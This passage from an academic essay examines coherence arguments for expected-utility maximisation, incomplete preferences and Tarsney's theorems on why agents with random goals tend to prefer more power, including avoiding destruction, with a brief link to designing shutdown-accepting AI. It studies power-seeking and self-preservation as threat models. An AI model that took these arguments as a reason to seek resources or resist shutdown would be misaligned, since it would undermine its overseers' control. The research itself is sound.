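Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him otherwise. Soares reconstructs their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In it, two traders, Alice and Bob, can each veto the market's trades. Alice vetoes an offer in which she would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Bob vetoes another in which Alice would gain three peppers and he would lose two mushrooms. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have broken even, and Alice could then have given Bob one of the peppers. Soares concedes that a system needs more than resistance to money pumps to have a utility function, because it must also not pass up certain gains. But he expects that AI systems powerful enough to matter will take such gains.

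Soares shows that the gain doesn't depend on side payments. In the example, an agent with two utility functions will receive one of two equally likely offers, the first worth (+3, −1) and the second (−1, +3). If each function has a veto, the agent turns down either offer and gets (0, 0). If it decides in advance to accept whichever offer comes, its expected gain on each function is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, so it gets (1, 1) in expectation, which is better on both. The agent then acts as if it maximised the sum of its functions, since either offer raises the sum by 2.

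Either offer will lower the score on one function when it arrives. Committee members who kept their vetoes would use them then, so their agreement has to be binding. The unanimity agent needs no such agreement because it compares lotteries by their expected score on every function, and so already prefers accepting both offers to refusing both.

One could resist this argument by judging gambles only by their outcomes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses a principle called Statewise Maximality, which says that an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is sure not to end in an outcome it disprefers. This principle allows the agent to refuse both offers, because it has no preference between (0, 0) and either (3, −1) or (−1, 3). The paper argues against the principle and defends Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives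 the same chances of outcomes the agent likes better. But Stochastic Dominance also allows refusing both offers, since the agent doesn't prefer either outcome to (0, 0). The argument for accepting needs the stronger assumption that the agent averages each utility function over the two offers.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) turns the idea into a general argument. John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. Their utilities, with David's first, are (1, 2) for mushroom, (2, 3) for pepperoni and (3, 1) for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy first and John ranks it last. Preferences among the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album have the same structure. In the proposed contract, John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

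Suppose that half the time they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, and their average utilities are (2, 1.5). With the contract, they accept both trades and end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises the averages to (2.5, 2).

If the second situation comes up three times as often as the first, the same contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the pair still gets anchovy three quarters of the time, but gets pepperoni instead of mushroom the other quarter. Each gains 0.25 on average.

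Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with any such pattern of gaps in its preferences can shift probability from a worse outcome to a better one by adding preferences at random, in the right proportions. Preferences without the pattern fit a single utility function, so the agent has a reason to keep adding preferences until it is a utility maximiser. They conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

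Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The members must agree about which offers are likely, although members who disagree might bet with or insure each other instead. The members also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell call inconsistent myopia. The contract is worth signing only if the right offers will come. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, John gains nothing by giving up his veto.

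### Undominated policies and weighted sums

The contract illustrates a general mathematical fact. Let F be the set of expected payoffs that an agent's policies can achieve, with one number for each utility function. F is convex if any weighted average of two achievable payoffs is also achievable, which will be so if the agent can choose between policies by tossing a suitably biased coin. If F is convex and no payoff in F dominates x, then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that

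w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ for every y in F.

The payoffs that are better than x on every function form a convex set that doesn't overlap F, so a line (or, with more functions, a hyperplane) separates the two, and its slope gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because a large enough improvement on the corresponding function would then fall on the wrong side of the line. The complete class theorem uses the same geometry, with circumstances in place of utility functions. F must be convex, as in the farmer's barley example. If an agent can't toss a coin and must choose among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), nothing dominates (4, 4), but no weights make it the best.

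In the example of the two offers, let the first function have weight w and the second 1 − w. The first offer is worth accepting if 3w − (1 − w) ≥ 0, which means w is at least 1/4, and the second is worth accepting if w is at most 3/4. Accepting both is therefore best if w is between these values. Accepting only the first, for an expected (1.5, −0.5), is best if w is above 3/4, and accepting only the second is best if w is below 1/4. Of the four policies, refusing both is the only one that is dominated.

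So avoiding dominated policies does not give an agent complete preferences, because it doesn't determine the weights. Even "maximise the sum" depends on the units. Multiplying the second function by 4 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it turns the offers into (3, −4) and (−1, 12). An agent that maximised the sum would now refuse the first. Soares agrees that the utility functions alone don't determine how to combine them, and says one also needs other information, such as what each party considers fair. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice to bargaining.

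The weights may also differ from one problem to the next. Given (1, 0), (0, 1) and any gamble between them, the bargaining agent tosses a fair coin. An agent maximising an equally weighted sum could do the same, since it would be indifferent between the options. If the first option improves to (2, 0), the bargaining agent still tosses a fair coin, because 2p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5, where p is the probability of taking the first option. Its expected payoff is then (1, 0.5), which maximises a weighted sum only if the second function counts twice as much as the first. An agent with fixed, equal weights would take (2, 0).

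When an agent can foresee two choices, changing the weights between them can leave it with a dominated total. Suppose it must choose between (3, 0) and (0, 2), and then between (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the payoffs add up. It might take (0, 2) and then (2, 0). Neither option is dominated on its own, but they total (2, 2), while the opposite choices would have totalled (3, 3). If the agent plans for both choices at once and can randomise, any undominated plan maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs, with the same weights in both choices.

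This seems to me the strongest reason to expect a capable agent to look like a utility maximiser. The further ahead it plans, the more of its choices have to fit one set of weights. Still, many sets of weights would work. The result also covers only the choices in the plan, whereas complete preferences would settle even choices the agent never expects to face.

### Planning without a contract

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only agents that refuse to trade what they have for anything that one of their utility functions ranks lower. An agent that compares whole plans will swap mushroom for anchovy in order to swap anchovy for pepperoni, even if it doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom. An agent that can't foresee the second swap will miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know that, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

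That leaves the case of a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted designer, which Wentworth and Lorell mention as a realistic one. The designer could be a person, evolution or a training process. Thornley grants that a designer might complete the agent's preferences, but denies that this always helps. For example, two situations might be equally likely. In one, an agent that picks the album can later swap it for the egg with a dollar, so picking the egg is a mistake. In the other, an agent that picks the egg can later swap it for the album with a dollar, so picking the album is a mistake. If the agent picks the egg with probability p, it errs with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so giving it a fixed preference doesn't help. If the first situation has probability 0.6, a fixed preference for the album cuts the error rate to 0.4. To cut it further, the designer has to give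 the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid the mistake even if its preferences stay incomplete.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalised the case for foresight. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent discards every option that it likes strictly less than another, then every option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this until it has nothing more to discard. Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality extends the rule to a series of choices by applying it to whole plans. The agent may follow a plan if the plan passes this rule's test now and the agent did not earlier have an acceptable plan that it strictly preferred.

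In the two-offer case, this rule excludes refusing both offers and permits the other three plans. In the money pump for Completeness, it lets the agent end with the egg and the dollar or with the album, but not with the plain egg.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never allow it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. He proves that agents who follow his rule are invulnerable when they know which choices are coming. Their preferences need not be fully transitive, but they must contain no cycle with at least one strict step. The result also holds under uncertainty, even when the agent's plans for later affect the probability of an earlier event, provided that the agent reasons backwards from the end and its preferences don't change. Strong Maximality without memory of earlier plans is not enough for an agent that reasons backwards. So Wentworth and Lorell's slogan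 is false if "utility maximisation" means having complete preferences.

### Do the gaps disappear in practice?

An agent could satisfy Petersen's theorems and still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He calls this trammelling, which he defines as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. He argues that trammelling does not occur when an agent knows its decision tree. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water.

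In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He said that the agent's actual behaviour matters for building systems that accept shutdown or correction, and the other plans it was permitted to pick don't. Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks the album over the egg plus a dollar may pick the egg plus a dollar next time.

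A longer example from the same discussion shows how many outcomes the rule allows. An agent first chooses either an egg or an album plus a dollar, and then either an egg plus a dollar or an album. It can end up with two eggs and a dollar, two albums and a dollar, one of each with two dollars, or one of each with no dollars. The rule excludes only the last. No single utility function that adds up the values of the items makes the other three all best, because an egg would have to be worth a dollar more than an album for two eggs and a dollar to be as good as one of each with two dollars, and a dollar less than an album for two albums and a dollar to be as good.

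Another reader raised a different objection. Suppose an agent holds an egg and can trade it for an album, then trade the album for an egg and a dollar. Petersen's rule allows the agent to end with the album or with the egg and the dollar, but not to keep the plain egg. So the agent will reliably trade the egg for the album, even though it has no preference between them. Petersen replied that neither of the two permitted endings had become mandatory. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the first trade has become mandatory. A preference gap between two options doesn't stop an agent from trading one for the other when doing so can lead to something better than what it started with. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

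Trammelling in Petersen's sense can occur when the agent gets options it had never considered. Suppose an agent trades an egg and a dollar for an album, and is then unexpectedly offered an egg alone for the album. It must refuse, even though it has no preference between the egg and the album, because it once had something better than the egg alone. Petersen proves that trammelling can't remove every gap in the agent's preferences. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, its choice will remain open among at least as many options as there are classes, because it may choose the best option in any class.

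The bound does not apply to the unanimity agent, because its options don't fall into separate classes. The egg scores (10, 2), the album (3, 9) and a postcard (1, 1). The agent prefers both the egg and the album to the postcard, but it can't compare the egg with the album. A weaker result still applies to this agent. If no two of the available options can be compared, and the agent prefers no option it has ever known about to any of them, it may choose any of them. Petersen notes that his argument for known decision trees is conceptual rather than formal, and that he has not covered cases that combine unforeseen options with chance.

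Wentworth and Petersen are partly answering different questions. Anyone who watches one agent carry out one plan can usually describe the agent as maximising some weighted sum, at least if it could have randomised. But no single utility function will predict what the agent will do if it hasn't yet picked a plan, or what many copies of it will do if each may pick a different one.

### Is there a force towards coherence?

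Grace's argument that incoherent systems have an incentive to reform themselves doesn't depend on a theorem. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple is in effect a committee with vetoes, because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second couple to settle their dispute eventually and drive off.

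Her other example is a digital assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is less useful than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it decides.

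In both examples, the agent has an incentive to stop wasting resources. It can do that by completing its preferences or by following Petersen's rule, and if it follows the rule, Grace's force no longer pushes it towards completeness. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell argued that completing its preferences would usually be simpler, because a tie-breaking rule is easy to describe and an agent that has one doesn't need to remember its earlier plans. This is plausible if the agent is nearly indifferent between the options it doesn't rank. If its utility functions conflict sharply, different tie-breaking rules will lead it to do very different things, and it may have no reason to choose one rule over another.

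Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. Grace's argument is about a system's real internal preferences, not the ones an observer might read into its behaviour, and Ngo says nobody has explained what such preferences are in a real system. He compares expected utility to health points in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who wants to understand a liver will learn little from those theorems. Another reader replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could help with that, but not with designing an artificial liver.

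The examples with pizzas and eggs stipulate the utility functions, so his objection doesn't affect them. But anyone applying the examples to a trained AI system would first have to show that the system has several standards it could reconcile. Shah made the related point that Grace's argument may explain how a system that weakly has goals comes to have them strongly, but not why an intelligent system would have goals in the first place.

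No one knows how strongly agents are pushed towards expected-utility maximisation. Grace observes that people still violate expected utility theory in well-known experiments, even though this force has had hundreds of thousands of years to act on them. She gives this little weight because engineers have taken only decades to build machines with abilities that took evolution far longer to produce, and because how fast a system reforms depends on how hard it is for the system to change.

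Bales doubts that the benefits of becoming an expected-utility maximiser always justify the change. According to Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales rejects the three claims that would let us predict AI behaviour from expected utility theory: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. If systems need not avoid all exploitation, a system's reasons to become a utility maximiser depend on how often it would otherwise lose something, how much it would lose, and the downsides of changing.

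*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that fully satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so it has to approximate. But this doesn't favour incomplete preferences, because Petersen's rule requires an agent to compare whole plans. An agent that can't find the best plan for one utility function is unlikely to find all the undominated plans for several. A system with limited computing power may keep some gaps in its preferences and also follow some dominated strategies.

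## When are more resources better by every standard an agent has?

The second premise of the dominance argument is that more resources are at least as good by every standard an agent has and better by at least one. This is easiest to examine for an agent with a single standard, the case Tarsney models.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do wherever it may have to choose, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, so it amounts to a lottery over outcomes. L(t) is the set of lotteries available to an agent at the start of a tree t, and the wider this set is, the more power the agent has.

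Suppose an agent cares who wins an election between A, B and C, and each candidate has a one-in-three chance without its help. With a small budget, it can raise any one candidate's chance to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others, and with a large budget, it can raise any one candidate's chance to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. It can also choose at random whom to back, which lets it produce any mixture of the lotteries its budget allows. If we plot the lotteries in a triangle whose corners represent certain victory for each candidate, the lotteries available on each budget form a smaller triangle, and the small-budget triangle lies inside the large-budget one.

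Tarsney wants to predict what an agent will choose when we know nothing about its final goals, so he supposes that its utility function is drawn at random. He puts three conditions on the draw. It must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. And it must have no chance of producing an agent that values every outcome equally, because such a system would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread.

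The simplest way for one set to be wider than another is to contain it. The tree t gives an agent more power than t′ in this sense if L(t) contains every lottery in L(t′) and at least one more. By Tarsney's Proposition 1, a random agent offered the two is then more likely to choose t. To prove it, he takes a lottery in L(t) but not in L(t′). Since agents can randomise, L(t′) is convex, so a line (or hyperplane) separates it from the extra lottery. The slope of that line gives a utility function on which the extra lottery beats everything in L(t′). Slightly different functions give the same result, and the agent has some chance of having one of them. On every other function, t is at least as good as t′, because the best lottery in L(t′) is also in L(t). An indifferent agent tosses a coin, so overall the random agent chooses t more than half the time.

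It doesn't always choose t. Suppose a donor adds to the small budget but lets the agent spend the money only on A. The agent can now raise A's chance of winning to 0.6, but it still can't raise B's above 0.4. If it cares only whether B wins, the donation doesn't help it.

Tarsney's second notion, interiority, rules this out. It requires L(t′) to lie inside L(t) without touching its boundary, as the small-budget triangle lies inside the large-budget one. By Proposition 2, a random agent then chooses t with probability 1. Any agent with goals values some outcome more than another. Since the best lottery in L(t′) is in the interior of L(t), the agent can shift a little probability from the outcome it values less to the one it values more and still be inside L(t). If our campaigner gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, its best expected utility rises from 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 with the small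 budget to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 with the large one.

Tarsney applies these two notions to several familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever will happen without it, and a surviving agent can bring about much the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power widen the set in every direction if they make the agent better at achieving any end, though Tarsney admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". It assumes, among other things, that the agent can leave its resources idle without losing any options it had before. The chess-playing agent could not do this, because its data centre took up wild land. Once it had the data centre, it could no longer get back to (10, 8), so its new set did not include its old one.

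Tarsney also discusses an objection by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that "power" can be defined so that its usefulness is a tautology, which makes the claim that power is useful uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the propositions have implications for behaviour, because an agent that strictly gains from having more power will also run some risk to get it.

A bigger limitation is that real options rarely nest, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney tries to compare such sets by how many outcomes an agent can influence and how strongly, ignoring which outcomes they are. He counts t as at least as powerful as t′ if L(t) contains a copy of L(t′) with the outcomes relabelled. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose t as t′, but not always more likely. In his example, the agent can take a lottery that gives A, B and C chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6,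 or it can go on to choose between two lotteries that have the same chance of C and better chances of B. The second path contains a relabelled copy of the first and something more. Yet agents that prefer A to B refuse it, agents that prefer B to A take it, and the two groups are equally common. If the copy lies in the interior of L(t), a random agent is strictly more likely to choose t.

No complete ranking of situations by power would work for every way of randomly drawing an agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. The agent can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0 should eliminate the fourth, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6.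 An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 should boost that outcome, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which choice is more likely depends on whether the draw tends to produce agents that are satisfied by many outcomes or by few, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about an agent's goals.

These difficulties shrink for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every lottery, so it contains every other set of options, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But he thinks his results may predict relatively little in a world of many agents, where no one can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power rules out goods such as a quiet private life.

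### Agents with several utility functions

Tarsney treats expected-utility maximisation as an assumption about how agents pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. The dominance argument is meant to avoid this assumption, so we need to know how far his propositions still hold when an agent has several utility functions. The extension below is a new derivation, not a result from Tarsney's paper.

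Let the agent's functions be u₁, …, uₙ, and let mₖ(L) be the highest expected score on function k of any lottery in L. If L contains L′, then for every k

mₖ(L) ≥ mₖ(L′),

because the lottery that gave the old maximum is still available. The agent doesn't need to trade one function off against another for this to hold. It can also keep whichever lottery it would have chosen from L′, and so do at least as well on every function at once. The weak half of the premise, that more is at least as good by every standard, therefore survives without complete preferences if the agent can keep its old choice.

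A strict gain is harder, because the functions may reach their maxima at different lotteries. Suppose that L′ lies in the interior of L. The agent can then adjust its old lottery slightly in any direction, but it needs a shift of probability that raises its score on every function. Write the shift as d, where dⱼ is the change in the probability of outcome j and the changes add up to zero. It raises function k if Σ dⱼuₖ(j) > 0. Some shift does this for all the functions at once unless there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that

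w₁u₁(j) + … + wₙuₙ(j) is the same for every outcome j.

If such weights exist, no shift changes the weighted sum, so no shift can raise every function. If they don't exist, some shift raises every function, by the same separating-line argument that produced weights for undominated policies.

The simplest case of conflict is two exactly opposed functions. Suppose that one gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. With the small budget, backing A gives (0.55, 0.45) and backing B gives (0.45, 0.55). With the large budget, backing A gives (0.7, 0.3) and backing B gives (0.3, 0.7). Backing C gives (0.5, 0.5) with either budget. The large budget raises the highest available score on each function from 0.55 to 0.7, but because the two scores always add up to 1, none of its options dominates any option under the small budget. A unanimity agent with these functions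 therefore has no reason, by its own standards, to prefer the large budget.

An agent may be unable to improve every function at once even if no two of them are opposites. If three functions each score a different candidate's chance of winning, the agent can't raise all three, because the chances always add up to 1. If there are only two functions, one for A and one for B, the agent can improve both by taking probability from C. Splitting its support evenly between A and B gives each a 0.35 chance with the small budget and a 0.4 chance with the large one.

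The chance that goals conflict this completely depends on how many goals and outcomes there are. Suppose there are three outcomes and three utility functions, with every utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Reversing a function, by replacing each utility u with 1 − u, gives one that was equally likely to be drawn. There are eight ways to reverse some, all or none of the three functions. Barring coincidences, exactly two of the eight leave the functions in complete conflict, so the probability is 1/4. The probability is zero when there are fewer functions than outcomes, so a handful of unrelated goals in a world with very many possible outcomes would almost certainly leave room for a gain on all of them. But nobody draws an AI system's goals at random, and developers might well give a system opposing goals, for instance by asking it to advance the interests of both sides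 in a dispute.

When the two functions are almost completely opposed, more resources bring only small gains. If the second function's score for C rises from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the highest total the agent can reach is 1.04 with the small budget and 1.06 with the large one. The larger budget is now better by the standard of dominance, but it raises the highest total of the two functions' scores by only 0.02.

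The dominance argument needs a gain on only one function, though, as long as there is no loss on the others. Suppose a third function, alongside the two opposed ones, scores only C's chance of winning. Backing C then gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) with the small budget and (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) with the large one, which is better by the third function and no worse by the other two. So an agent with two opposed goals can still have a reason to want more money, provided it also has a third goal that money can advance without setting back either of them.

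All these functions score outcomes. If one of them also scores the agent's own conduct or position, and scores it lower when the agent holds more power, then the larger set is worse by at least one standard. Tarsney raises the possibility of such preferences, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so more powerful options might still be the likelier choice on balance. That reply applies to random agents with one utility function. A single aversion leaves a unanimity agent without a preference for power, however strongly its other functions favor power.

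### What the agent does with its extra options

A better option doesn't help an agent that will choose something else. An expected-utility maximiser always takes its best option, so the highest score available to it is the score it will get. A unanimity agent won't necessarily get the highest available score on each of its functions. Suppose its only option is (5, 5), and it is then allowed to choose among (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The highest available score on each function has doubled. But none of the three options dominates another, so the agent may choose (10, 0), which lowers its score on the second function from 5 to 0.

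If the new options are slightly worse, the agent can lose on both functions. Suppose it can choose among (5, 5), (9, 0) and (0, 9). Again, none dominates another. An agent that picks one of the three at random has an expected score of 14/3, or about 4.67, on each function, which is less than the 5 it would get without the extra options. A unanimity agent can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans at the start, because it will discard "pick at random" as worse on both functions than "take (5, 5)". An agent that can't trust itself to follow a plan has a reason to turn the new options down.

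Economists have modelled agents that would do so. In *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment*, Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper (2009) consider a decision maker that is unsure of its future preferences, expects to still be unsure when it has to choose, and dislikes choosing between options it can't rank. It ignores any option that would be inferior whatever preferences it turned out to have. Of the remaining options, it would rather have fewer.

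The bargaining agent has a complete ranking, and extra options never lower the product it maximizes, but they can lower the score of one of its utility functions. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) gives the best-known example. Let the fallback be (0, 0), and suppose that the agent can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and any gamble among these and the fallback. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75), with a product of 0.5625. Now let the agent reach (1, 0.7) as well. A gamble that gives (1, 0.7) with probability 0.75 and (0, 1) otherwise yields (0.75, 0.775), which matches the old choice on the first function and improves on it on the second. But Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7), which raises the product to 0.7 and lowers the second function's score from 0.75 to 0.7.

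Kalai and Smorodinsky's own rule moves in a straight line from the fallback towards the point where both parties would get their maximum, and stops at the last achievable point. Here the line runs towards (1, 1) in either set. The rule picks (0.75, 0.75) from the smaller set and roughly (0.77, 0.77) from the larger one, so both parties gain. But the rule guarantees that a party won't lose from an enlargement only if the other party's maximum stays the same. Suppose the agent can reach (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the rule picks (1, 1). If the agent can now reach (2, 0) too, the line runs towards (2, 1) and the rule picks (4/3, 2/3), which cuts the second function's score by a third.

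Any rule that never chooses a dominated option must lead to such losses in some cases. Suppose an agent can get only (1, 0) or the fallback. It must take (1, 0). Likewise, it must take (0, 1) if the fallback is the only alternative. Now suppose it has both options and any gamble between them. For neither function to do worse than it did with one of the smaller sets, each must get an expected score of 1, but the two expected scores can't add up to more than 1.

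More resources can therefore be "better by every standard" in the sense that every standard has at least as good a best case, or that the agent can keep what it would have had. The outcome may still not be better by every standard once the agent has used the resources. For a bargaining agent, it may be more useful to ask how the agent decides whether to acquire the resource. If it compares situations by the product it will reach, it takes the larger set in Kalai and Smorodinsky's example. If each function has a veto, as in Wentworth's committees, the second function's veto blocks the larger set unless there is a prior agreement on how to share the gain.

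Even an agent that decides by the product can do worse with more options if it deliberates afresh at every step. Suppose J gives (1.1, 0.1) and K gives (0.1, 1.1), the fallback is (0, 0), and each coin toss between J and K lowers the result by 0.01 on both functions. If the agent can toss only once, it expects (0.59, 0.59), a product of about 0.35. If the coin picks J, the agent has (1.09, 0.09), a product of about 0.1, so it would toss again if it could. If it is allowed up to ten tosses, it will use all ten and can expect only (0.5, 0.5). This happens even if the agent foresees it, because at every stage the product it expects from continuing to toss is higher than the product from stopping. The option of nine more tosses has made it worse off on both functions. It would not have harmed an agent that had decided to toss once and keep the result.

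### When free information is unwelcome

Information can also give an agent more options. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Without a forecast, there are two plans: take it or leave it. With a forecast, there are four, because the person can also take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain, or only if it isn't. The original two plans remain available, since the person can ignore the forecast. Tarsney counts free information as power for the same reason.

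The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an expected-utility maximiser that revises its beliefs in the standard way. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof in terms of averages. An agent that doesn't learn must choose one act for all cases, so it chooses the act with the highest average utility. An agent that learns can choose the best act in each case, so its average utility is at least as high.

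They illustrate this with two urns, one full of black marbles and one full of white. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and the agent may take a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. If it must decide without knowing the urn, it takes the bet, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it can find out the urn first, it bets only when the marble comes from the black urn, and its expected gain rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

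Good's result fails for some agents that don't have precise degrees of belief. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such agents may even pay to avoid free evidence. In Bradley and Steele's version, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks one of the urns. Before the agent learns which one, its probability for black is exactly 0.5, since the two urns average out. Afterward, its probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever urn was picked. Statisticians call this dilation. The expected value of the bet goes from exactly 1 to anywhere between −1 and 3.

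The agent's next choice depends on its decision rule. If it maximises its worst expected utility, it would refuse the bet after learning and get 0, so beforehand it would pay any amount less than 1 to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele defend a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose any option unless some alternative has higher expected utility under all of its probability functions. The unanimity agent chooses in a similar way, but with several utility functions instead of several probability functions. They prove that an agent following the permissive rule may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. This is somewhat reassuring if paying for ignorance is irrational, but less useful for predicting what the agent will do, because the rule allows it to gather information without requiring it to.

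Buchak (2010) argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may also do better by not gathering evidence. Ye works through an example with three states, whose probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in those states, and a riskier one pays −1, 4 and 0. An expected-utility maximiser prefers the riskier lottery, because its expected utility is 1.17 and the safer one's is 0.67. A risk-averse agent might instead start from the worst payoff and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. This agent prefers the safer lottery, which it values at 0.28, to the riskier one, which it values at 0.14.

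Now suppose the agent can learn for free whether the third state holds before it chooses. If it does, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, the other two states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent values the safer lottery at 1.11 and the riskier one at 1.22, so it will choose the riskier one. Before learning, the agent values this plan at 0.14 and deciding at once at 0.28, so it prefers not to find out.

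Peter Wakker traced such failures to violations of Independence, so we should expect the bargaining agent to have the same problem. In the original example, J is (1, 0), K is (0, 1), and M is a fair coin flip between them. The agent prefers M to J, but prefers "half J, half K" to "half M, half K". Suppose it gets K if a separate coin lands tails, and its choice of J or M if that coin lands heads. If it must choose before seeing how the coin lands, it chooses J, but if it sees heads first, it chooses M. So it would rather commit to a choice before it sees the result.

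Maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make free information safe, because Good's proof also assumes that the agent can tell what its evidence is. Ye describes a clock whose single hand points to one of four evenly spaced positions, 1 to 4, on an unmarked face. Someone who glances at it can rule out only the position opposite the hand, and can't tell which one that is, because then they would know where the hand was. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, winning 40 cents if right and losing 60 if wrong. Without looking, they have no reason to bet. If the hand is at 2, looking leaves them with 1, 2 and 3, so they become two-thirds confident that the position is odd, bet on it and lose. They lose in the same way wherever the hand is.

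Ye responds by restricting the principle to agents that are certain they will follow whichever plan looked best at the outset. For such agents, more informative evidence is never worse, since it adds plans and removes none. The risk-averse agent can look and still take the safer lottery. In Bradley and Steele's example, the agent can plan to take the bet whatever it learns, and that plan is worth exactly 1 under each of its probability functions. The bargaining agent can look at the coin and still choose J. In each case, the extra information did harm only because it changed what the agent would later choose.

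### Options that other agents respond to

Even an agent that follows its plan perfectly can lose by gaining an option, if others act differently because it has that option. Suppose a supplier will send an agent goods on credit, and the agent will make a profit of 2 by selling them and paying the bill. The agent then gains the option of keeping the goods without paying, which would give it a profit of 3. If the supplier finds out and expects the agent to use this option, it will send nothing, and the agent will get 0. The agent would therefore pay up to 2 to give up the option in a way the supplier could verify.

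Information can hurt in the same way. If a customer has seen a private flood forecast and the insurer knows this, the insurer may refuse to offer cover at the old price. Ignoring the forecast doesn't help the customer, because the insurer still knows the customer has seen it.

These cases don't contradict Proposition 1, because the new set of lotteries doesn't include the old one. The supplier's response is part of the decision tree, and once the agent has the power to keep the goods, the supplier doesn't send them on any path. An agent can therefore gain resources without widening its set of lotteries. Resources widen the set only if the agent can still get the old results by not using them, and in dealings with others this may require hiding the resources or credibly promising not to use them.

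More power for one agent need not mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can get its way only if the others can't stop it. Propositions 1 and 2 don't establish how often power will be rivalrous, and Tarsney leaves the question open.

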